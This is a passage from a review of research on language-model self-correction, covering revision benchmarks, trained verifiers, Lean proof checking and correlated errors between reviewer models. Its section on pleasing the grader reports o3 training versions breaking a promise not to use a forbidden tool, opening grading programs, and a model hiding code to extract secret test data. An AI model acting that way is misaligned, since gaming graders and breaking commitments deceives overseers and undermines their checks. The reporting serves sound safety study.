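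Unreadable or badly prompted first answers may also explain some of the gains that Tie and colleagues report. They tested revision methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over many models. Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 75.1% to 81.8% on a harder mathematics dataset. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. One model started at 7.5%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the first answers were badly prompted or graded. The benchmark also doesn't compare the revision methods with majority voting.

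Their most useful figures show how often revision corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its answer, answers them and then revises. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, it corrected 52.1% of its wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of its right ones. Revising every answer would have raised its accuracy by only about 0.2 points, because 88.3% of its first answers were already right. At these rates, revision lowers accuracy once more than 88.6% of first answers are right.

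### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

To repair its reasoning deliberately, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the error and fix it. Overall accuracy doesn't show which of these steps failed. In the training experiment example, a critic might notice that the number of runs looks odd, trace this to a line of the script, and rewrite the line.

Tyen and colleagues found that the models they tested were poor at locating mistakes, so they tested repair separately by supplying the location. They went back to the first wrong step in a solution by PaLM 2 and had the same model rewrite that step, with some randomness, until it produced something different. The model then completed the solution from there. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen location.

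| Task | Wrong answers repaired: true location | Wrong answers repaired: random location | Right answers spoiled: true location | Right answers spoiled: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
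| Closing brackets in the right order | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Using the true location of the mistake helped on every task. But on the first four tasks, using a random location repaired at least roughly half as many answers, so part of the benefit came from trying again. Some random locations will also have been at or before the true mistake, especially in short solutions. The procedure could turn right answers into wrong ones because some solutions reach the right result despite a mistake.

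Each rate for wrong answers is based on at least 255 solutions, but most of the rates for right answers are based on only 45. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the task of tracking shuffled objects, revision would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The projected fall is based on three of 45 right answers becoming wrong after revision.

Tyen and colleagues also simulated a less reliable mistake locator. On most tasks, it had to be right about 60% to 70% of the time before the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers made wrong. The best of the five models they tested was right 53% of the time. Having models check every step in turn didn't solve the problem, because more checks meant more chances of a false alarm, and the models were more likely to report mistakes in solutions that had none.

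### Are stronger models worse at repairing their errors?

A stronger model may be better at finding errors, but its own errors may also be harder to find. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) examined this with 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li collected each model's wrong answers and asked the model whether each solution was correct. In a separate prompt, Li asked it to check each step and correct any errors.

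| Model | First-try accuracy | Errors detected | Errors repaired | 95% confidence interval for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 6–35% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 of 168 (27%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 of 148 (29%) | 22–37% |

Li calls the strongest model's lower repair rate an "accuracy-correction paradox" and suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. The evidence for this is thin. The confidence intervals overlap, and DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5 with three more repairs. Li's argument that DeepSeek's errors were more often mistakes of logic or interpretation than of calculation relies on the models' own classifications of their errors. Two of the three models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) and Claude 3 Haiku (early 2024), are also old.

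Still, the idea is plausible, and the arithmetic makes it important even if the repair rates are really equal. DeepSeek repaired five errors, so spoiling five of its 470 right answers, about 1%, would have cancelled the gain. GPT-3.5 would have had to spoil 45 of its 332 right answers, or almost 14%. Li tested only wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether revision would have raised or lowered any model's overall accuracy.

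Claude repaired nearly three times as many errors as it detected, which also complicates the division into three steps. When asked to correct a solution, a model may solve the problem again and get it right without ever identifying the mistake.

Li also gave the models hints about where the error was. With hints, GPT-3.5's repairs fell from 45 to 26 and Claude's from 43 to 19. Li writes that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8. This doesn't contradict Tyen and colleagues, whose hints came from human annotators and a checking program. Li's hints came from the models themselves and may have pointed them to the wrong step.

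### Locating errors in structured reasoning

Models may locate their errors more accurately if they write their reasoning in separate steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, write their reasoning as steps that each contained a single observation, calculation or deduction. When an answer was wrong, the model had to name the first faulty step. The system then kept everything before that step and had the model continue from there.

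The researchers first used an answer key to decide which solutions needed repair. With the key, the method achieved gains of 15% to 31%, depending on the model. It repaired 34% more wrong solutions than a version in which the model saw the same reasoning as continuous text and had to quote the faulty passage. Both versions used the key, so the difference is good evidence that the structure helps.

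The reason seems to be that the structure helps the models go back far enough. They located the error at or before its true position in 36% to 90% of cases with the structure and in 17% to 67% without it. Repairs succeeded 2.7 times as often when the part they kept was free of errors. (The "true" positions come from three Claude models, which agreed unanimously 68% of the time.)

These results are more encouraging than those of Tyen and colleagues, but the task was also easier. In the older study, models had to decide whether a solution contained a mistake and, if so, identify the exact step. Here, the answer was already known to be wrong from the answer key, and choosing a step before the mistake still counted as success. The larger models often named the exact step, so the more lenient scoring doesn't fully explain the improvement.

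Without the answer key, the models had to decide which solutions to repair. They corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and spoiled 3.9% of those that were right. At these rates, the break-even accuracy is about 73%, so a model that already gets 80% right would become less accurate by using the method. The longer the loop ran, the worse the models became at recognising a right answer. A variant that passed the model's own criticism from one stage to the next did better, and for models with at least 14 billion parameters it matched or outperformed Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification. Samanta and colleagues conclude that detecting errors is still the main obstacle.

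### Evidence that revision can help

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) provide the main recent evidence for intrinsic self-correction in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks where they expected a second look to help.

The clearest gains were on satisfiability problems, where revision improved the performance of all five models on a set of 234 problems. Solving one means finding values for variables that meet every condition in a list, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false". Finding these values can take a long search, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the list.

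| Model | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% |

The models corrected many wrong answers and changed very few right ones to wrong. Claude corrected 42 of its 57 errors and made no right answers wrong. Mistral had the highest rate of right-to-wrong changes, at 2.1% of all its answers, or about 6% of those that were right.

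Results were mixed on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. All five models improved significantly on its open-ended tasks, but only two did on its multiple-choice tasks. Of the other three, one improved slightly and two got slightly worse, but none of these changes was significant.

Stav and colleagues report repairs and damage as shares of all questions. On open-ended BBEH, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite started at 38.2%, gained 14.8 points from repairs and lost 9.6 to damage, ending at 43.4%. On multiple-choice BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 35.0%, gained 12.75 points and lost 13.25, ending at 34.5%. Dividing repairs by the share of answers that were initially wrong gives c, and dividing damage by the share that were initially right gives d. The table also includes Claude's results on the satisfiability problems and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of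 expert knowledge.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired (c) | Right answers spoiled (d) | Break-even accuracy | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, open-ended BBEH | 38.2% | 24% | 25% | 49% | 43.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice BBEH | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34% | 34.5% |
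| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 14% | 13.5% |

Gemini improved even though it changed a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones, because most of its first answers were wrong. In the last row, Claude changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones and still ended with five more right answers than it started with. A model that rejected every first answer and guessed among the remaining options would also improve from a start this low, scoring about 22% with five options per question. A gain on a very hard multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise its errors.

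### Did revision help, or just more reasoning?

Some of the improvement may come from differences between the prompts. On open-ended BBEH, the first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine" and give the exact answer requested. Another prompt then asked for a critique, and the revision prompt let the model think step by step. On the satisfiability problems, only the revision prompt told the model to check every condition in turn. Stav and colleagues made sure that the revision prompts added no information about the problem, but the extra encouragement to reason could also have improved the first answers if the first prompts had included it. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the first prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, only two of the five models improved significantly.

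Several of the revision prompts also didn't identify the answer as the model's own. The satisfiability prompt called it a "proposed solution", and the prompts for two word games attributed the first guess to another player. This should have reduced the blind spot that Tsui found for errors in a model's own turn. It also means the experiment tested a particular way of presenting the work, which Huang and colleagues didn't use.

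The study does not compare revision with resampling at equal compute, which Stav and colleagues leave to future work. A rough calculation for satisfiability shows why the comparison matters. Suppose the model solves each problem twice instead of revising its first answer, and a short program keeps whichever solution meets all the conditions. If the two attempts were independent, Claude would solve 94% of the problems, DeepSeek 95% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 85%, which is about the same as with revision or slightly better. Only Mistral did clearly better with revision, at 65% against 57%. Resampling would do worse than these estimates in practice, because a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again, but it remains unclear whether revision is the better use of a second call. The program would also be external feedback, and a pipeline that can include it has little reason to rely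 on the model's own check.

### Which tasks benefit from revision

The best predictor so far of how much revision helps is how easy an answer is to check compared with how hard it is to produce. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 kinds of task in BBEH for how easy answers were to check and how much reasoning the task required. The average gain from revision correlated with ease of checking (0.65) and with the reasoning required (0.54). It had almost no correlation with first-try accuracy (0.05), so the link with ease of checking is not just due to some tasks having more room for improvement.

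In line with this pattern, revision raised accuracy by 13.4 points on puzzles about who is lying and by 12.7 on calculations with dates and times. It lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on film recommendations and by 3.4 on recognising sarcasm, where the model has no reliable way to check its answer. But the ratings are only a rough guide. Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained the most, 16.2 points, despite a below-average rating for ease of checking. The bracket task was rated easiest to check but gained only 3.1 points.

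Kamoi and colleagues add tasks whose answers divide into parts. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name by asking separately where that person was born, which is easier than producing a complete list. They expect few real tasks to have this property.

First-try accuracy still limits how much revision can help within any one task, because a model that is nearly always right can spoil far more answers than it can fix. In principle, a pipeline could avoid this damage by revising only the answers most likely to benefit. Zhang trained classifiers to select them from signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On BoolQ, revising everything lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. The method failed badly in some cases, such as Corr2Cause, where Qwen3-Coder-30B would have gained almost 28 points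 from revising everything but gained nothing with the classifier. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, and training such a classifier requires an answer key.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five revision prompts for the same first answers on BoolQ, and all five prompts lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least. Prompts that pushed harder for a change increased the number of right answers made wrong by more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

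When a model is asked only to find problems with the analysis in the report on the training experiment, it has no clear test for whether it has found one. A more specific request is to compare the number of runs in the log with the number in the results table, which the model can check if it can see both.

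## Training models to correct themselves, and adding outside checks

The revision experiments so far tested what a model does when a prompt asks it to check its work. Poor results could mean that language models can't judge their own reasoning, or only that their training never rewarded them for doing so. Developers can test which is true by training a model on problems with known answers and rewarding good revisions. They can also have something outside the generator evaluate its answers, such as a second model trained as a judge, a set of tests, or a program that checks proofs.

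### Teaching a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers to competition mathematics problems. The model answered a problem, was asked to correct the error "if any", and answered again. Rewards during training were based on the answer key, but the model had no access to it when tested on 500 new problems.

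The researchers first tried fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. One set of examples contained conversations in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. Another paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. The table compares these attempts with SCoRe, the method they later developed, and with the prompts from Self-Refine.

| Method | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
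|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 23 | 79 |
| No training, Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 16 | 21 |
| Fine-tuning on successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 27 | 98 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 27 | 18 |
| The same, plus right–right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 29 | 7 |

Fine-tuning on successful repairs made the damage worse, probably because none of the examples showed when to leave an answer alone. Adding pairs of right answers to the other training set stopped the model from making right answers wrong, but also from correcting wrong ones.

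Kumar and colleagues trace these failures to two causes. The first is that a model's mistakes change as it learns. The training examples contained the original model's mistakes, so the trained model got better at repairing those but worse at repairing its own new ones. Similarly, fine-tuning Gemini 1.0 Pro on pairs increased the share of another model's faulty programs it could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, but revising its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

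The second cause is that a model can score well in training by giving its best first answer and then repeating it. Reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts and makes the successful ones more likely, solves the problem of outdated mistakes but not this one. When the researchers used the standard form, the first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them did not grow.

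SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can't raise its score by answering better the first time, so it has to learn to change its answers. In the second stage, both answers count, and there is a bonus for progress. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the total reward is

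r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

where α is a constant, ideally larger than 1. If α is 2, a repair earns 3 points, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 1. On paper, a model could do best by getting the first answer wrong on purpose and then repairing it. The results show no sign of this, since first answers became more accurate. Leaving out either the first stage or the bonus cut the gain from revision roughly in half.

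The abstract reports a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Before training, revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4. Nearly all of the improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The number of such changes fell from 79 to 7, while the number of wrong answers corrected rose only from 23 to 29. Part of the original loss was also due to the revision prompt, which suggested that there might be an error. With the Self-Refine prompts, the model lost only one point even before this training.

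Still, revision is much safer when it spoils fewer right answers. At the untrained model's rates of repairing and spoiling answers, revision would lower accuracy for any model that was initially right more than 24% of the time. At SCoRe's rates, that threshold is 86%. The share of wrong answers repaired rose from 10% to 14.5%, which may understate the improvement, because the problems SCoRe initially got wrong were probably harder on average than those the untrained model got wrong.

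Comparing SCoRe with a model trained in a similar way to give a single answer is a fairer measure of what revision adds. The single-answer model was right 61.8% of the time, 2.6 points below SCoRe's second answer. Kumar and colleagues also made the equal-compute comparison that many earlier studies lacked. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5.

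On short Python tasks, SCoRe training helped mostly by increasing repairs. The trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, as it repaired 15.2% of all programs and broke 3.0%. Without the training, the model repaired 7.9% and broke 4.9%. So at least part of the weakness in self-correction that Huang and colleagues found in 2023 came from how models were trained, although even the SCoRe-trained model left about six in seven of its wrong mathematics answers uncorrected.

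### Do reasoning models change their minds?

Reasoning models seem to revise their work without being asked, and often recheck answers they have already reached. Developers usually train them by rewarding correct final answers, with no separate reward for correcting mistakes.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this reconsideration changes anything. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another model marked every line where the reasoning reached a possible answer, and a program compared each answer with the answer key. People reviewed a sample of 426 marked answers and agreed with 94% of the marks.

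More than 90% of the reconsiderations kept the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first possible answer made up 17% to 48% of the total, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% understates how useful reconsideration is, because it is a share of all reconsiderations, including the many that followed a right answer, which needed no correction. The effect on accuracy is a better measure. When Kang and colleagues stopped Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it generated 30% less text, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The later reasoning had therefore removed about a fifth of the errors the model would otherwise have made.

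The method also misses any correction that comes before the first possible answer. If a model corrects a slip in the third line of its working, the study counts only a correct first answer. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) gives some evidence that models can do this. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model often identified the first wrong step in solutions to arithmetic and equation-solving problems. But each solution contained a single planted error, and the model's task was to find it.

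Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of their first answers rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reconsideration rose by only 0.1 and 0.3. This fits the finding by Kumar and colleagues that training with ordinary rewards mostly improves a model's first answers. Fine-tuning on more examples of successful repairs didn't help either. The resulting models replaced a wrong answer with a right one in only about 4% to 6% of their next attempts, whether such examples made up none or all of the training set.

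These results can be reconciled with Tsui's finding that reasoning models recover from nearly all errors placed in their own turn. Tsui inserted errors that the models usually knew how to fix, whereas Kang and colleagues studied answers that the models had reached after long reasoning of their own. A model that has reached a wrong answer this way is less likely to find the right one easily.

This kind of correction is intrinsic when the model is in use, but the model learned it from external feedback, because an answer key or a set of tests determined which attempts earned a reward. It is uncertain how far the skill extends to tasks without such keys, which include much alignment research. SCoRe's training carried over from one set of short Python tasks to another, which is a small change in task. For an analysis like the one with the crashed runs, a developer would first have to create the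 key, perhaps by planting errors in sound analyses.

### A generator and a trained verifier

Mathematical proofs present the same difficulty. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, and a model can reach a correct result through faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs and then used its judgments to train a proof generator. The judge, called a verifier, also acts as a critic because it lists the faults it finds before giving a score.

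The training began with 17,503 competition problems, with proofs written by an earlier DeepSeek model. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier received more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

A verifier trained this way could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it reported. The mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers used these grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The meta-verifier's average grade for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. Because the verifier was trained to earn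 high grades from the meta-verifier, this rise is weaker evidence of improvement than new grades from mathematicians would have been.

Next came the generator. Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Khullar and colleagues saw a similar effect when models rated code they had just written. The remedy was to reward accurate self-assessment:

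reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

The quality of the self-assessment depends on how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's and on whether the faults it lists are real. A fatally flawed proof can earn 0.24 if the generator lists its faults accurately, but earns nothing if the generator presents it as perfect. A correct proof that the generator scores as correct earns 1. Because the verifier's score enters both parts of the formula, the generator learns to report the faults that the verifier would find, but has no incentive to report those that the verifier would miss.

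As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If enough analyses gave the same low score and survived this check, the proof received that score. If the check confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. The researchers sent disputed proofs to mathematicians or dropped them from the training set. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and the researchers report that its scores agreed well with expert judgment.

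The generator and the verifier are also closely related. Each generator started as a copy of the current verifier, later verifiers started from a model that combined both skills, and in the final tests a single model did both jobs. Repeated checking is the main protection against both accepting the same bad proof. In the most intensive setting, a proof had to pass 64 analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of catching a certain flaw, there would be a 96% chance that at least one caught it. But if the model has a misconception that makes the flaw look valid, all 64 can miss it. In training, such a proof would receive a score of 1 and train the next verifier to accept others like it.

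The best evidence that this seldom happened comes from mathematicians who graded the final proofs. They judged five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad fully solved. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, they gave the proofs 118 of 120 points, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, and when the generator failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own work. Some other results in the paper, including the gains from repeated revision, rely on the verifier's scores, so they can't reveal errors that the verifier shares with the generator.

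### When a program decides

In formal mathematics, a computer program makes the final check on a proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which every step is explicit. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, regardless of how convincing the proof looks.

In August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Claude model wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean. In several earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used a shared platform that recorded how the statements depended on one another and which still needed a proof.

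The agents also reviewed one another's work. Before trying to prove a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true, which exposed several false statements early. But Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false statement that passed one agent's review. A second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. After an objection, an agent rechecked a different statement it had approved and found that its argument was wrong.

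These cases show that agents running the same model don't always make the same mistakes, although a few selected excerpts can't show how often their mistakes coincide. Because of the checker, the reviewers' errors could do much less harm. If a false statement had passed every review, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove it, but the kernel would not have accepted it as a theorem.

Axiom Math used the same kind of check on an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. In the process they found a problem in a published argument for one of the main steps, the Unbalanced Group Theorem.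 Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof takes a different route at that point.

Both projects used closely related agents to produce and review an enormous amount of work, and both succeeded. We can learn little from their success about how reliable such agents would be without the kernel.

Tests for a computer program are also external feedback, but they cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. Suppose a function should return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. A faulty version never compares the first two numbers. It fails only when the sole drop is at the start, as in 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, so it would pass any set of tests that doesn't include such a list. A formal proof can cover every possible list, if the formal description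 of the task is right.

### What a proof checker leaves open

In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this function to show how a formal description can go wrong. They asked a Qwen model 30 times to translate the task into logic. Only five translations were correct. Eight made the same mistake of allowing the answer −1 even for lists that contain a drop. A vote among the 30 would have chosen this incorrect translation, and a checker using it would have accepted the faulty function's answer for 6, 0, 1, 2, 3. No program can fully rule out this kind of error, because only the user knows what they meant the task to be.

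Dai and colleagues reduce the risk by having a model write the description separately in two formal languages designed to make it hard to reuse the same structure. They accept the result only if a program proves the two versions equivalent. This raised the share of accepted descriptions that were correct by 12.0% on one programming benchmark and 42.9% on another, compared with the best alternative they tried. A model that misreads the original request may still make the same mistake in both languages.

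For Fermat's Last Theorem, this risk was small. The statement fits on one line, people wrote it, and a separate program confirmed that it matched a reference version. The agents wrote the statements of the 29,511 intermediate theorems, but a badly chosen one could not weaken the final result, because the kernel had traced that result back to the axioms. Anyone who reuses the intermediate theorems does need to be careful, because some are restricted versions of the famous results they are named after. The project's documentation warns against citing these as the general theorems. The classification of finite simple groups has a longer statement, which refers to families of groups and 26 individual ones, so a reader has to check more definitions to be sure it means what was intended.

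The software can also contain errors. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that one of Lean's functions for cutting up text gave different results depending on how Lean ran it. The proof used both results to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The fault was outside the kernel, and the proof's list of assumptions included an extra one. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days.

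Anthropic had guarded against hidden assumptions of this kind. The platform had checked each theorem separately, so the team rebuilt the whole proof as one project that would fail if it used any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. A second kernel, written independently in another programming language, also accepted the proof.

### Learning to please the grader

Training against a grader can also teach a model to aim for the grader's approval even when this differs from what its developers or users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from different points in a single reinforcement learning run that did not include safety training.

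Normally the grader rewards what the developers want, so a model's behaviour doesn't show which of the two it follows. To tell which, the researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and the users or developers preferred another, and a second copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that follows the grader should change its style with the grader's supposed preference.

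Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less during training. This makes it unlikely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents. However, the trend was clear on only two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

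The researchers then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

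The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it less honest. The change came from the documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty. Although those documents also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred finishing the task, the late version still kept its promise 91% of the time. Its honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. These results describe unreleased versions of one model and may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

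Højmark and colleagues use "grader" for any automated process that scores a model's output, including one that runs tests, so the findings are not specific to model judges. But some graders make it easier than others to score well without doing the task well. A generator trained against a verifier is rewarded for any proof the verifier accepts, including one with a flaw that the verifier tends to miss. Getting a flawed proof past a proof checker is much harder, because the generator would have to find a bug in the software or change the statement being proved.

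Tests leave more room for error, because a program can pass all of them and still fail on other inputs. This is more likely if the generator can find out what the tests contain and write the program to fit them. Højmark and colleagues report that on some of their tests, versions of o3 searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of attempts. They also cite an evaluation by the research organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests.

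## How far related models share errors

Many research results can't be tested by running code or proved in Lean, so pipelines often use a second model to check them. The second model helps only when it rejects a false result that the generator accepted. How often it does so depends on its own accuracy and on how much its errors overlap with the generator's.

### How many errors a reviewer catches

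On a set of false claims, the generator accepts a share p₁ as true and the reviewer accepts a share p₂. The correlation between their errors is r. False agreement is the share of claims that both accept, which would be p₁p₂ if the errors were independent.

Correlation adds to this. The covariance of the two errors is the share both models accept minus p₁p₂, and r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. An event that happens with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

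false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the generator and the reviewer each accept 10% of 1,000 false claims, so the generator makes 100 errors. If r is 0, the reviewer accepts 10 of those errors and catches the other 90. If r is 0.26, the share of claims that both models accept rises from 1% to 3.3%, and the reviewer catches about 67 of the generator's errors. If r is 0.36, it catches about 58. If r is 1, it catches none because it makes exactly the same errors.

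*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports averages of 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. The table shows what these values would mean for reviewers of different accuracy if the generator accepts 10% of false claims.

| False claims the reviewer accepts | Errors caught at r = 0 | At r = 0.26 | At r = 0.36 |
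|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 78% | 71% |
| 10% | 90% | 67% | 58% |
| 20% | 80% | 49% | 37% |

An unrelated model catches more of the generator's errors than a related model of equal accuracy. But a related model with an error rate of 5% catches about 71% of them, more than an unrelated model with an error rate of 10%. The two would catch the same share if the related model's error rate were about 6.6%.

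These error rates measure only how often a model accepts false claims. A reviewer that rejected everything would catch every error, so a team choosing a reviewer also has to measure how often it rejects true claims.

### Does a different family help?

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. The models came from five families and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The claims ranged from single facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, to statements about a passage or a film review.

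The main results come from two kinds of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's activations. A mass-mean probe is based on the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe is fitted by logistic regression.

| Probe | r, same family | r, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
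|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. False agreement was also lower across families than within them with one probe, but it was higher with the other.

Part of the reason is that two of the five families had only one model each. These two models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, the correlations within and across families were closer, at 0.36 and 0.30 with mass-mean probes and 0.42 and 0.38 with logistic probes. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with mass-mean probes, and 8.4% for both with logistic probes. Among models of similar size, the remaining differences could easily have been due to chance.

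Gorbett and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the benefit of crossing families "largely illusory". A fall from 9.8% to 8.9% removes about a tenth of the shared errors, and in the example with 10% error rates, going from 0.36 to 0.26 removes about a fifth. The models in the study had higher error rates, so more of their shared errors would have occurred even if the models were independent.

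Their practical point holds, though, because individual pairs differed far more than the family averages did. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair and the dataset. Choosing the pair with the least correlated errors did not always minimize false agreement. The models in that pair were less accurate, so on the simple factual claims they jointly accepted 4.9% of the false ones, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

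One limit on applying the study to a pipeline is that its family averages describe probes, which a user of a commercial model can't build. However, the models' own yes-or-no answers had an average correlation of 0.25 over all pairs, close to the 0.28 for mass-mean probes, so the probes are probably a fair guide to the general size of the overlap.

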